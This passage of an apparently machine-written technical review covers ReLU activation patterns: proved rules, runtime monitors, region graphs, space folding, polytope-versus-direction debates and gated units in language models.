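On CIFAR-10, rules were proved only within boxes around particular images, and only against one other class. With a box ten times the usual size and a tolerance of 10%, the proof succeeded for three of seven images.

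### Removing conditions that the proof does not need

Adding a condition to a rule can only make it easier to prove, because fewer inputs remain to check, but it can also reduce coverage. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) therefore starts with a long rule that the solver can prove and removes conditions as long as the solver can still prove it. The simplest method tries removing the condition on each unit in turn. A faster one removes the conditions on random groups of units, and a third keeps only the conditions on units whose state changes when an image is altered to fool the network. The table shows the results for the digit 0 in an MNIST network of the same design.

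| Method | Units in the rule | Solver calls | Test 0s covered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rule, 1% tolerance | 751 | 1 | 71.51 |
| Free one unit at a time | 480 | 751 | 98.78 |
| Free random groups | 532 | 33 | 93.01 |
| Keep units that altered images change | 618 | 15 | 81.32 |

On breast cancer data, freeing units one at a time shortened the rule for one class from 102 units to 31 and raised its test coverage from 81% to 95%. Many conditions in the original rules reduced coverage but weren't needed for the proof, so removing them weakens the trade-off between coverage and proof.

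"Minimal" here means that removing any remaining condition makes the proof fail or exceed a five-minute limit. Removing conditions in a different order could produce a different, possibly shorter, rule. A proof also counts as successful if it covers only inputs in a box around a reference image, and the reported results do not distinguish these proofs from proofs over all inputs. The coverage figures also need checking, because the later paper gives 70% for the original digit 1 rule and the earlier one gives 84%, although the network design and tolerance are the same.

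Network size remains the main obstacle. Geng and colleagues could only estimate rules for VGG-19, an ImageNet classifier with 8,192 units in its fully connected hidden layers, because no solver could check the rules.

*Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) uses full codes instead of partial ones. It uses the affine formula of each region to check networks that certify a control system's safety. Each check is simpler than for a partial code, but it covers only one region.

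### Whether a proved rule is an explanation

A proof that the on/off states of 480 units guarantee the digit 0 does not show what those units respond to. It explains why the network classified an image as 0 only by listing which units were on and which were off. In the three-unit network, "h3 is off" is informative because we can translate it into x1 + x2 ≤ 1. Gopinath and colleagues acknowledge in their 2019 paper that rules are useful explanations only if people can understand them.

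Gopinath and colleagues translate the rules into conditions on the input. For the aircraft network, they calculated ranges of distance, angle and speed within which a rule must hold. They also started from one input and let its values vary, one by one, while the rule still held. This showed that for one combination of distance and angles, the speeds of both aircraft did not affect the advice. Experts on the system confirmed that this property was valid and said they had not known about it. For digits, they could only draw sample images from the ranges, so the viewer has to guess what the images have in common.

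Another approach connects units with features that people have already named. In *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks*, Formica, Gregis and colleagues (2025) repeated earlier work of this kind on MNIST and a second dataset and found higher precision than the original studies. As with decoding tests, however, high precision does not show that the network uses the feature. *NEUROLOGIC* (2025) treats hidden units with activations above a threshold as signs of a class's features, but acknowledges that these units sometimes fire for other classes and that its rules may include many units of little relevance.

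Geng and colleagues leave the meaning of individual units to future work. As indirect evidence, they made heat maps for VGG-19 using only the units in an estimated rule, and the maps looked almost the same as the originals. This suggests that the selected units carry much of the evidence for the class, but it doesn't show what each unit contributes.

A proof also guarantees only what the network will output, not that the output is correct. Geng and colleagues show an image labelled 7 that satisfies a proved rule for the digit 1, so the network classifies it as a 1.

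### Flagging codes that never occurred in training

Codes can also help detect unreliable predictions without a proof. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, store the late-layer codes of all correctly classified training images, separately for each class. The monitor warns when a new input's code differs by more than a chosen number of bits from every stored code of the predicted class. On MNIST, where the network misclassified 1.19% of validation images, requiring an exact match flagged 7.66% of images and caught about 69% of the errors, but nine in ten warnings were false alarms. Allowing two bits to differ reduced the flagged share to 0.6%, and nearly a third of those warnings were errors, but the monitor caught only about 16% of all errors. To detect images unlike the training data, Olber, Radlak and colleagues (2023), in *Detection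 of Out-of-Distribution Samples Using Binary Neuron Activation Patterns*, extend the idea to convolutional layers and search for the nearest stored code in each layer. They report high performance on seven image datasets. An unfamiliar code shows that the network is in a state it did not reach in training, but its answer may still be right. The monitor misses errors that have familiar codes, and it can also miss unfamiliar inputs, because a ReLU network can give similar codes to inputs that are far apart (*Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, 2026).

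## Mapping data and training with distances between codes

Code monitors compare each new input's code with stored codes. Distances between many codes can also map how a network arranges its inputs and how that arrangement changes during training. As with decoding tests, the map is evidence of learning only where it differs from an untrained network's map.

### Codes as a graph

When an input crosses one unit's boundary, one bit of its code normally flips. The regions form a graph with a node for each region and an edge between any two that share a face. In the three-unit network from the first section, the graph has seven nodes and nine edges, and node 110 has edges to 100, 010 and 111.

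Two bits flip at once if two units switch in the same place. In CantorNet, which Lewandowski and colleagues designed by hand, a second-layer unit switches off exactly where a first-layer unit that feeds it does. Gaines and Bi (2026) note in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* that almost all settings of the weights produce no such coincidences.

In a network with more than one hidden layer, regions whose codes differ in one bit need not touch, although Liu, Cole and colleagues (2023), in *ReLU Neural Networks, Polyhedral Decompositions, and Persistent Homology*, state that two regions share a face if and only if their codes differ in one bit. Suppose the three-unit network has the extra unit h4 = ReLU(f − 0.5). The inputs (0.1, 0.1) and (1, 1) then have the codes 1100 and 1110, a Hamming distance of 1. But f is at least 1 everywhere on h3's boundary, so h4 is on there.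 Along any path between the two inputs, h4 has to turn on, then h3 has to turn on, and then h4 has to turn off again, which makes three crossings. For this reason, Gaines and Bi recommend measuring the shortest path through the graph. Hamming distance takes much less computation because it needs only the two codes.

Gaines and Bi also prove that, for almost all weights, a region has at most 2d neighbours on average, where d is the number of inputs:

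1. Each face separates two regions, so the average number of neighbours is twice the number of faces divided by the number of regions.
2. Add the units one at a time, layer by layer. If a new unit's boundary consists of k flat pieces, each piece splits one region, which adds k regions.
3. The new faces are these k pieces, plus one for each place where the new boundary cuts an old face in two. The boundary has d − 1 dimensions, so by induction there are at most (d − 1)k such cuts.
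4. Every k new regions therefore bring at most dk new faces. The faces never outnumber the regions by more than d to 1, and the average is at most 2d.

Networks with four inputs and four layers of 16 units, trained on clusters of random points, had about 624,000 regions with 7.85 neighbours on average, just below the limit of 8. The limit also applies to untrained networks, so an average close to it is not a sign of learning.

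On house prices, MNIST and CIFAR-10, regions containing training data tended to have more neighbours than other regions. Region size might explain this, because any point is more likely to land in a large region, and large regions tend to have more neighbours. A comparison with random points, or with the same data in an untrained network, would show how much of the difference comes from training.

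### Folding

Deep networks can give distant inputs similar codes. An example is the earlier |x| network, whose first-layer units are ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), with an added second-layer unit, ReLU(0.5 − |x|). The table shows the code as x moves from −1 to 1.

| x | Code | Hamming distance from the start |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to −0.5 | 010 | 0 |
| −0.5 to 0 | 011 | 1 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 101 | 3 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 100 | 2 |

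The distance falls at the end because the third unit returns to its original state. It depends only on |x|, so it switches on at −0.5 and off again at 0.5. (Two bits flip together at 0 because the first two units share a boundary.)

With a single hidden layer, the distance can never fall along a straight line, because each unit's boundary is flat. The line crosses each boundary at most once, so a bit that flips stays flipped. A fall therefore requires a unit in the second layer or later, whose boundary can bend.

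Lewandowski, Eghbalzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *On Space Folds of ReLU Neural Networks*, measure folding along a segment as

χ = 1 − (largest distance from the start) / (total number of bit flips).

In the example, χ = 1 − 3/4 = 1/4. χ is above zero exactly when at least one unit switches more than once. It can depend on direction. For the codes 000, 111 and 001, it is 2/5 forwards and 3/5 backwards.

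In the small MNIST networks, which had 60 hidden units arranged in two to ten layers, folding increased with depth. The correlation was 0.987, but that figure comes from the random seed with the best-performing networks. Larger networks folded more often. Some folding occurred on 35% of segments between digits in a network with two layers of 30 units and on 97% in one with two layers of 300, so the mere presence of folding is uninformative in a large network.

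Lewandowski, Pisoni and colleagues (2026) tracked folding during training in *Exploiting Space Folding by Neural Networks*. They trained a network with two layers of 256 units on CIFAR-100 for 100 epochs and measured the median χ of the segments that folded. It was lowest for the untrained network and rose along with validation accuracy. The untrained network is the right starting point, but many things change steadily during training, including the size of the weights. Training a network on random labels would test whether the rise has anything to do with the classes. The 2025 paper lists that experiment as future work.

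They also found that well-trained networks folded more between images of the same class than between images of different classes. They conjecture that a network has to fold each class into a more compact shape. The finding may partly repeat the results of decoding tests, because if two images of the same class have similar codes, many of the bits that flip between them have to flip back, which raises χ.

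### Finding loops and clusters

Persistent homology detects shapes, such as loops, in a set of points from the distances between them. For a given threshold r, it links every pair of points at most r apart and fills in every triangle whose corners are all linked. As r increases, clusters merge, and loops appear and then fill in. A loop that lasts over a wide range of thresholds probably reflects the shape of the data, while a short-lived one is probably noise.

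Suppose eight inputs lie evenly around a circle, and a network has four units whose boundaries all pass through the centre, each separating a different pair of neighbours. Neighbouring inputs then differ in one bit and opposite inputs in four. At r = 1, the links form a ring. At r = 2, triangles fill in along the rim but leave the middle open, so we can tell from the codes alone that the inputs lie on a loop. At r = 3, triangles reach across the centre and the loop disappears.

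Liu and colleagues applied persistent homology to the Hamming distances between the codes of sampled inputs. They report that the codes preserve enough information to detect the topology of shapes in the input space, even in networks trained for unrelated purposes. The method needs codes only for the sampled points. Mapping every region is much harder, and their example full maps are of networks with two layers of three units and three layers of ten.

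The detected shapes probably belong to the data, since the purpose of the training made little difference. Codes in a wide untrained layer already reflect the angles between inputs, so a circle around the origin should appear as a loop before any training. A loop that appeared in the codes or disappeared from them during training would be more informative about learning.

*Topological Signatures of ReLU Neural Network Activation Patterns* (Bosca, Tanweer and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the graph of codes divides along a classifier's decision boundary. It uses the Fiedler vector, which assigns a number to each node so that connected nodes tend to have similar numbers. Splitting the nodes by whether their numbers are positive or negative gives two parts with relatively few edges between them.

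They tried this on two sets of points in the plane, with networks of 12 and 15 hidden units that classified every point correctly. The division put 19.05% of the regions containing training data in the wrong class for one dataset and 10% for the other. The first figure would correspond to 4 of 21 regions. When they gave more weight to regions with more training points, both error rates fell to zero.

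The weights reflect where the data is concentrated, although they do not use the class labels. If the classes form distinct clusters, the weighted division might separate them even in an untrained network, but Bosca and colleagues do not report testing this. They also draw an edge between any two codes that differ in one bit, which can connect regions that do not touch.

### Codes over training time

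In another experiment, Bosca and colleagues tracked the regions of a network as it learned the motion of an oscillator. They added the corners, edges and regions of its map in random order and counted the loops at each step. The largest number of loops equals the number of regions, so this method largely counts regions. Over 25 runs, the map tended to become simpler during training, with abrupt changes when the training error spiked. Hanin and Rolnick saw the number of regions rise in networks that memorised random labels, so whether the number rises or falls seems to depend on the task.

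In *Studying the Evolution of Neural Activation Patterns During Training*, Hartmann, Franzen and Brodehl (2021) compared layers of 20-layer image classifiers on CIFAR-10. They recorded one code per image position, with a bit for each channel, and counted how often each code occurred over the whole training set. To compare two moments in training, they took the smaller of each code's two counts, added these up, and divided by the sum of the larger counts. For example, if code A occurs three times and code B once at the first moment, and each occurs twice at the second, the similarity is (2 + 1)/(3 + 2) = 0.6.

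Most codes changed in the first few steps, consistent with the early flips that Srivastava and colleagues saw. The table shows how similar a plain convolutional network's codes were during training to its codes at the end. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, dropped at epoch 100.

| Part of the network | Channels | Before the drop | Shortly after |
|---|---|---|---|
| First block | 16 | about 50% | about 97% |
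| Second block | 32 | about 17% | about 60% |
| Last block | 64 | 6–7% (last layer) | about 30% |

Hartmann and colleagues conclude that lower layers settle first, but longer codes are less likely to stay unchanged. If every bit in the network had an independent 4% chance of differing from its final state, 52% of 16-bit codes would be unchanged, compared with 7% of 64-bit codes. The layers would then seem to settle from the bottom up even though their units were equally stable. Comparing the share of flipped bits per unit would avoid this problem.

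Rising similarity to the final state is also weak evidence of learning. A network whose weights drifted at random would also approach its final state, and smaller steps would keep it closer. *Informationflow in Deep ReLU Networks* (Hartmann, 2025) builds on this work and describes an early phase with large changes to the codes, followed by a more linear phase of fine-tuning.

*Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why* (Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk, 2024) studies grokking, a sudden improvement on new data long after a network has fitted its training data. It measures local complexity, the density of unit boundaries in a small neighbourhood of an input. This density indicates how readily the input's code changes when the input moves slightly.

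Local complexity around the data falls, rises, then falls again, according to the summary in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026). During the second fall, boundaries move away from the data points and become denser near the decision boundary. The network also becomes more resistant to adversarial perturbations, which are small input changes designed to cause errors. This can happen long after test accuracy has levelled off.

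He and colleagues may have found smaller regions around the data in trained networks because they measured them before the boundaries moved away. In an untrained network, the boundaries do not depend on the labels, so we would not expect them to gather where the classes meet. Their movement is therefore better evidence of learning than a change in the number of regions, but this does not show that the movement causes the resistance to perturbations.

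The clearest account of how codes affect training comes from a very restricted case, in which Chaudhari and Moura freeze the random weights of a network with one hidden layer and train only the biases. A small change to a unit's bias affects the output only if the unit is on, and the size of the effect does not depend on how strongly the unit fires. Each input's code therefore determines how its output responds to a training step. In the three-unit network, raising the first two biases by 0.01 raises the output by 0.02 for every input with code 110 or 111, however far apart the inputs are.

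As long as no bits flip, training is an ordinary linear regression with the bits as features. When a bias change makes a bit flip, a new regression begins from that point. Chaudhari and Moura trained such networks on 30 points:

| Hidden units | Bits flipped per training input | Share of bits | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 32 | 12.5% | about 0.006 |
| 16,384 | 231 | 1.4% | about 0.00000003 |

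The wider network fitted the data far better, although a much smaller share of its bits flipped. A network could keep all its initial codes whether it learned nothing or learned a great deal by adjusting how it uses them.

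## Regions or directions as the unit of meaning

Comparing codes helps identify the concepts a network has learned only if regions correspond to concepts. Most researchers instead treat each concept as a direction in activation space.

A direction usually involves many units, because single units are often polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) shows a unit in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to both dog noses and metal poles. A unit in the language model GPT2-Medium responds to commas in lists, to adjectives such as "small" and "tired", and to some prepositions.

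A common explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has units, so the concepts' directions can't all be at right angles. Suppose a layer outputs two numbers and represents three concepts, with directions 120° apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only the first concept is present, the activation vector is (1, 0). The next layer computes a reading for each concept by taking the inner product of this vector with the concept's direction, which gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The two negative readings are interference, and a ReLU sets them to zero. If the first two concepts are both present, the vector is (0.5, 0.87) and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The ReLU again sets the absent concept's reading to zero, but the readings for the two present concepts are 0.5 instead of 1.

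Superposition therefore depends on the ReLU, and the case for regions starts from the objection that directions alone leave the ReLU out.

### The polytope lens

Black and colleagues propose describing networks by their regions, which they call polytopes. They record which units are on from a chosen layer onwards, so each on/off pattern defines a region of that layer's input space rather than of image space.

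Their first argument is that scaling a layer's activations can change the prediction even though their direction stays the same. In a linear network without biases, doubling the activations doubles every class score and leaves the predicted class unchanged, but in a ReLU network it can switch later units on or off. When they scaled up the hidden activations for a photograph of a cougar, the prediction changed to cheetah. In the three-unit network from the first section, the input (0.3, 0.4) gives f = 0.7, doubling it gives 0.6, and tripling it gives −0.1, so a classifier that used the sign of f would change its answer when the input was tripled.

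They also argue that similar codes should mean similar processing. Neighbouring regions usually differ in one bit, so the network applies nearly the same weights in both unless the switching unit's weights are unusually large. A concept would then correspond to a group of nearby regions with similar functions. Similar codes mean similar processing only on average, and codes 110 and 111 in the three-unit network are an exception.

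Black and colleagues derive three predictions:

1. A polysemantic direction overlaps with several groups of regions, each of which has a single meaning.
2. Boundaries are denser between inputs of different classes than between inputs of the same class.
3. When an activation vector grows or shrinks, the predicted class tends to change where boundaries are dense.

### Clusters with a single meaning

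To test the first prediction, Black and colleagues collected activations from a middle layer of InceptionV1 and several layers of GPT2-small, and clustered them with the HDBSCAN algorithm. Most clusters had one recognisable meaning, such as a type of animal, strings of DNA or an emotional state. Clustering GPT2-small's codes by Hamming distance also produced recognisable groups. One group in an early layer contained "http" and "https", and groups in later layers contained terms for groups of patients in medical trials or references to figures and tables.

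The direction view predicts such clusters equally well, because vectors with similar directions and lengths are close together. Clustering the codes doesn't distinguish the two views, since the Hamming distance between codes depends heavily on the angle between the vectors, even in an untrained network. Repeating the clustering on an untrained GPT2-small would show how much of the grouping comes from this effect, but Black and colleagues don't report this control. GPT2's activation function is also smooth, so the signs of its pre-activations do not mark exact regions.

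Another experiment by Black and colleagues supports directions as the unit of meaning. They used non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates each activation vector as a weighted sum of shared directions, to find 64 directions in layer 4 of GPT2-small. They looked at which code clusters contained the activations closest to each direction. Most directions had a single meaning, and the same was true in InceptionV1. They accept that some directions keep their meaning across all the regions of a layer, so a researcher could find the concepts these directions represent without knowing about regions.

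### Boundaries between classes

The second prediction has stronger support. Black and colleagues recorded codes from a late layer of InceptionV1 to the output. For each pair of images, they calculated the density of boundaries by dividing the Hamming distance between the codes by the ordinary distance between the activation vectors. The density was lower for pairs from the same class than for pairs from different classes. The difference was small but very unlikely to be due to chance (t = −14.7). It appeared only in the trained network and grew in layers closer to the output.

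Some of this difference may come from the measure itself. Suppose all boundaries pass through the origin at random angles, unrelated to class. Two vectors of length 1 at an angle of 60° differ in a third of their bits and are 1 apart, which gives a density of 0.33. At 90° they differ in half their bits and are 1.41 apart, which gives 0.35, or 6% more. If training reduces the angles between images of the same class, it could lower their relative density without placing any extra boundaries between classes. Comparing pairs at the same angle would rule this out.

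Folding between the two images can also make the Hamming distance too low. In another experiment, Black and colleagues largely avoided this problem by measuring density locally along paths between images. Density was highest in the middle of the path, where the predicted class changed most, but they describe the trend as weak.

Even a stronger result would be compatible with directions in superposition. A ReLU has to place boundaries between overlapping directions to remove interference, and Black and colleagues give this as one of their reasons for expecting the result. The experiment supports the idea that boundaries are related to meaning, but it does not show that regions are a better unit of description than directions.

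### Scaling an activation vector

Black and colleagues consider the third prediction only partly supported. They scaled activation vectors in an earlier layer of InceptionV1 and found a dense band of boundaries about halfway between the original vector and the origin. The band also appeared for random vectors, but not in an untrained network. When they lengthened the vectors, however, the class often changed where boundaries were sparse.

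The three-unit network shows how this can happen. Along the direction (0.3, 0.4), the only boundary is at 1.43 times the original length, but f changes sign at 2.86 times, well inside region 111. The output there is 2 − x1 − x2, which becomes negative when x1 + x2 exceeds 2. The class can therefore change within a single region, so region boundaries don't define the range in which a direction keeps its meaning.

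### Grouping regions

One objection to the polytope lens is that there are far too many regions to interpret individually. Neighbouring regions can also compute nearly the same thing, as Gamba and colleagues found in wide networks, which means many boundaries may be irrelevant to meaning. Inside a region the network is affine, so directions describe its behaviour, and Black and colleagues themselves say that the two views are identical there.

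Black and colleagues group similar codes and interpret the groups. Directions still matter, but their meaning may hold only locally. The disadvantage is that each input belongs to only one group. If 20 concepts can each be present or absent independently, 20 directions are enough to describe every combination, but a separate group for each combination would require about a million groups. Black and colleagues recognise this limitation and suggest looking for components of codes that can be active together. They are unsure whether the benefits of regions justify giving up directions that are valid everywhere.

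### Newer comparisons

*From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) combines regions with local directions in two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. The method fits up to 32,000 Gaussian distributions to each model's activations. Each Gaussian defines a region with a centre and ten directions of variation around it. Some regions contain one word in different contexts, while others cover a theme such as films. A broad concept such as emotion can span several neighbouring regions.

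They compared this method with sparse autoencoders, which describe an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The regions were better at locating the parts of an activation that affect particular behaviours. Moving activations towards a region's centre also steered the models' text more effectively in most settings, typically doubling the score for coherence and relevance to the concept. These results favour local descriptions over a single set of global directions. They are not evidence about on/off codes, though, because the regions are clusters of activations whose edges are not where units switch on or off.

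Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *MonoQPM*, did use on/off states. They studied image classifiers that represent each class with at most about five features, and split each polysemantic feature into separate concepts:

1. Take the correctly classified training images from all classes that use the feature.
2. For each channel in a number of layers, record the share of positions that are on.
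3. Reduce these numbers to one dimension, chosen to separate the classes.
4. Fit a mixture of bell curves along this dimension, treat each curve as a concept, and assign the classes to concepts.

In one test, they trained networks on a mixture of 200 bird species and 196 car models. Many features were used for both birds and cars, but after splitting, no concept was, in any of three architectures. The method received no bird or car labels, but step 3 uses the class labels, and bird classes probably differ more from car classes than from one another, so this separation is easier than it sounds.

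The practical benefit was measured with conformal prediction, which outputs a set of classes that contains the correct one at a guaranteed rate. At a rate of 88%, splitting the features reduced the average set on ImageNet to 66% of its original size. The table shows how plausible the incorrect classes remained for ResNet-50 (lower is better). The last column gives results for a simpler method that groups classes by their output weights in the original network.

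| Data | No splitting | Split by on/off states | Split by average activations | Split by output weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 2.75 | 1.97 | 1.94 | 2.00 |
| Cars | 1.92 | 1.47 | 1.43 | 1.39 |
| Birds and cars | 3.82 | 2.69 | 2.72 | 2.71 |

Splitting the features clearly helps, which is good evidence that they were polysemantic. But on/off states have no consistent advantage over average activations, and a method that uses neither does about as well. The experiment therefore doesn't favour regions over directions.

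In *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*, Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026) look for directions among the regions' functions. For each input, they add up the rows of the matrix that the network applies in that input's region, and they call the sum a centroid. The three-unit network has one output, so its matrix has a single row, and that row is the centroid. It is (1, 1) for code 110 and (−1, −1) for code 111.

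They tested this idea on Fashion-MNIST images coloured in ten colours. When colour was unrelated to the class, a linear probe could still identify it from the network's activations. A probe on the centroids could identify colour only to the extent that colour helped with the task. Centroids may therefore avoid a weakness of decoding tests, which can detect information that the network doesn't use. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained to distinguish likely from unlikely text also transferred better to true and false statements when they used centroids.

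However, adding up the rows can hide what a region does. If the three-unit network had a second output equal to −f, the rows would cancel and every centroid would be (0, 0). Centroids also depend on the weights, not just the gates, so their success is not evidence that the codes alone are enough. In transformers, which usually have smooth activation functions, centroids describe a local approximation rather than an exact region.

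### Features as sets of units

In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) propose that a feature corresponds to a set of units that compute it, which they read from the signs of the weights. They call this feature channel coding. A feature's code lists these units and can be found without running the network. Once training ends, the code stays the same for every input, unlike an activation code, which varies from input to input.

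The simplest example is a feature that is present when two inputs, x1 and x2, are both 1. Each input is either 0 or 1, so

ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

is 1 if both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. Every unit in the feature's set performs this same calculation. If the set contains units 4 and 10, both units have a weight of 1 on x1 and x2 and a bias of −1. Both switch on when x1 and x2 are 1, and both stay off when only one of them is.

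When each feature uses several units, the sets can overlap. Suppose another feature, x3 AND x4, uses units 4 and 7. If only x1 and x3 are 1, unit 4 receives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 and switches on, although neither feature is present. But units 7 and 10 stay off, so the next layer can detect that neither set is fully active.

Adler and colleagues found similar sets in trained networks. One network had 16 inputs, 16 hidden units and one output, and learned to detect whether both inputs were 1 in at least one of eight pairs. In the units with positive output weights, the two inputs in each pair had almost identical weights. The set for x3 AND x11 was units 0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15, and the set for x9 AND x13 was units 0, 6, 8 and 14. Other units had negative output weights and mostly responded when only one input of a pair was 1, which counted as evidence against the pair.

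Unit 4 belonged to the sets for four different pairs, so it was polysemantic. The network had twice as many units as pairs, so each pair could have had its own unit. Polysemantic units therefore don't require a shortage of units. Adler and colleagues suggest that gradient descent tends to find overlapping solutions because they far outnumber the non-overlapping ones.

These sets are compatible with the direction view, because each can be written as a vector with 1 for every unit in the set and 0 for the rest. Adler and colleagues say that sets with little overlap give nearly perpendicular directions. The two sets above share units 0 and 6, so the cosine of the angle between their vectors is 2/√(6 × 4) = 0.41. The angle is about 66°, so interference in this small network is considerable.

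### Decoding trained networks

Adler and colleagues could recover almost the entire formula from the first-layer weights of networks that had learned the pairs well. They matched each input with the other input whose weights had the most similar pattern of absolute values. This procedure ignores the signs, so its success is not evidence for reading features from signs. Rescaling a unit could also change the result, but not the signs of the weights.

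Signs mattered more in a task where the network had to detect four consecutive 1s among 128 inputs. For each possible position of the pattern, Adler and colleagues listed the hidden units with a positive output weight and positive weights on all four inputs, which were about 13 of the 128 hidden units. They then checked whether the units in each set were active enough to indicate the pattern.

Across 50 trained networks, this decoder was more than 92% accurate at detecting the pattern, compared with about 99% for the networks themselves. It also found the exact set of positions for more than 82% of inputs, although the networks had learned only from yes-or-no labels. The sets of units therefore capture much of the computation, but the decoder also uses magnitudes, because it compares activations with numerical thresholds.

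### Limits of feature channel coding

Larger formulas eventually leave too little room for the sets. Adler and colleagues trained networks with 32 inputs on formulas made up of ANDs of four inputs each. About half the hidden units had positive output weights, and each of these had about 16 positive input weights. An AND needs four positive weights in the same unit, so each unit has room for about four ANDs. With j hidden units and k ANDs, the average number of units per AND is therefore at most about

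(j/2) × 4 / k = 2j/k.

Training errors began when this average fell below 1.5 to 2, which happened when there were about as many ANDs as hidden units. Adler and colleagues conclude that the networks have no "Plan B" when the sets no longer fit.

The averages are hard to interpret without comparing them to chance. If half the weights are positive at random, four particular weights are all positive in 1 of 16 units. A network with 64 hidden units has about 32 with positive output weights, so random signs would give each AND about two units, as many as the trained network has when errors begin. With 16 hidden units, random signs would give each AND only 0.5 units on average. The average alone therefore can't explain the errors. The number of ANDs with no unit followed the error rate closely, which is more direct evidence.

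Networks with several outputs reached a similar limit. With 32 hidden units and eight ANDs per output, accuracy on all outputs together was 97.30% for two outputs and 95.05% for three. With four outputs, the network had 32 ANDs, as many as it had hidden units, and the error rate was around one third.

All these networks had a single hidden layer, and most received separate true-or-false inputs. In a deeper network, each layer receives overlapping sets from the layer before, so a researcher has to disentangle them before interpreting the signs of the layer's weights. When a known matrix mixed the inputs before the first layer, Adler and colleagues disentangled them by multiplying the layer's weights by that matrix. The same calculation doesn't work for later layers because of the ReLUs between them, and Adler and colleagues leave that problem to future work.

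## On/off codes in language models

The debate over regions and directions is harder to settle in language models because most no longer use units with exact on and off states. Large language models are usually transformers, which process text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next one. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. Both blocks add their outputs to a running total called the residual stream. The feed-forward block has a hidden layer, whose units are the closest counterpart to those of an image classifier.

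### Which language models have ReLU units

| Activation in the feed-forward block | Models |
|---|---|
| ReLU | OPT |
| GELU | GPT-2, BLOOM, Falcon |
| Gated unit with SiLU (SwiGLU) | Llama, Mistral, OLMo, Qwen 3, DeepSeek-V2, Kimi K2 |
| Gated unit with GELU (GeGLU) | Gemma |

Meta's OPT models, released in 2022, use ReLU. *ReLU Strikes Back* (2023) notes that most other models already used different activation functions, and *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) describes SwiGLU as standard in many open models. The difference in quality seems small. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) compares ReLU and SiLU in models with 1.5 billion parameters and finds the same final loss, with slightly higher task accuracy for SiLU.

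Researchers can also convert a trained model by replacing its activation function with ReLU and training it a little longer. *ReLU Strikes Back* did this with Falcon and Llama, and performance recovered quickly. According to *Turbo Sparse* (2024), conversion raised the share of inactive units in Llama-2-7B from 40% to 67%. The 40% figure must depend on a tolerance for near-zero outputs, since the original model uses SiLU, which is almost never exactly zero.

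Even in OPT, the exact formula from the first section holds only within a feed-forward block, from its normalised input to its output. A code does not determine an affine function for the whole network, because attention multiplies quantities that all depend on the input, and normalisation divides by a quantity that also depends on it.

### What an off unit still passes on

SiLU multiplies the pre-activation z by the sigmoid of z. GELU multiplies z by the probability that a standard normal random number is below z. Both are close to ReLU for large positive or negative values but differ from it near zero.

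| z | ReLU | GELU | SiLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | −0.004 | −0.14 |
| −1 | 0 | −0.16 | −0.27 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.73 |

GELU reaches its lowest value, about −0.17, near z = −0.75, and SiLU reaches about −0.28 near z = −1.28. A SiLU unit that is "off" at z = −1 therefore has an output more than twice as large in magnitude as one that is "on" at z = 0.2. The on/off bit still shows the sign of the output, which is how Göring and colleagues use it in their small SiLU and GELU image classifiers, but no longer shows whether the unit contributes.

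A threshold on the size of a unit's output may be closer to the original meaning of "off". *ReLU² Wins* (2024) counts a unit as inactive when its output is small, and reports that LLaMA's performance hardly changes until about 70% of units are inactive. Under this definition, the code depends on the threshold, and a unit with an output just above zero can count as inactive.

### Which bit to record in a gated unit

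A SwiGLU unit computes two weighted sums, g and u, of its input and outputs SiLU(g)·u. The gate, SiLU(g), multiplies u, so the output's sign can differ from the gate's.

| g | u | SiLU(g) | Output | Gate bit | Output bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.76 | 1.76 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | −1 | 1.76 | −1.76 | 1 | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | −0.27 | −0.27 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | −0.27 | 0.27 | 0 | 1 |

Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, point out that reversing the signs of both the weights that compute u and the unit's outgoing weights leaves the model's function unchanged. This reverses the output bit for every input but does not change the gate bit. The gate bit is therefore the better counterpart to a ReLU's bit, but it omits whether the unit adds its outgoing weights to the residual stream or subtracts them. *Language Model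 Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) keeps this information by describing a unit's positive and negative firing separately.

Replacing SiLU with ReLU makes the gate exactly zero when it is closed, but does not restore the affine formula. When the gate is open, the output is g·u, the product of two linear functions of the block's input, so it is quadratic in that input.

Gerstner and Schütze also found a unit in OLMo-7B that seems to act while its gate is off. Its outgoing weights affect the prediction of the word "again". After the token "once", which "again" could plausibly follow, the gate value g is slightly negative and u is positive. The unit's small negative output then makes "again" more likely, whereas a ReLU gate would have blocked that output. They conclude that negative gate values can play a crucial role, but they base this on the weights and activations of one unit.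 They leave experiments that disable such units to future work.

A trained model can also depend on large gate values, even though another model can learn the task without them. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) found that suppressing these values in small trained SwiGLU models lowered performance. It also reports results for two models trained from scratch with a gate whose output peaks at g = 0.88 and then declines. One performed slightly better than ordinary SwiGLU models and the other slightly worse, both within about 0.1%.

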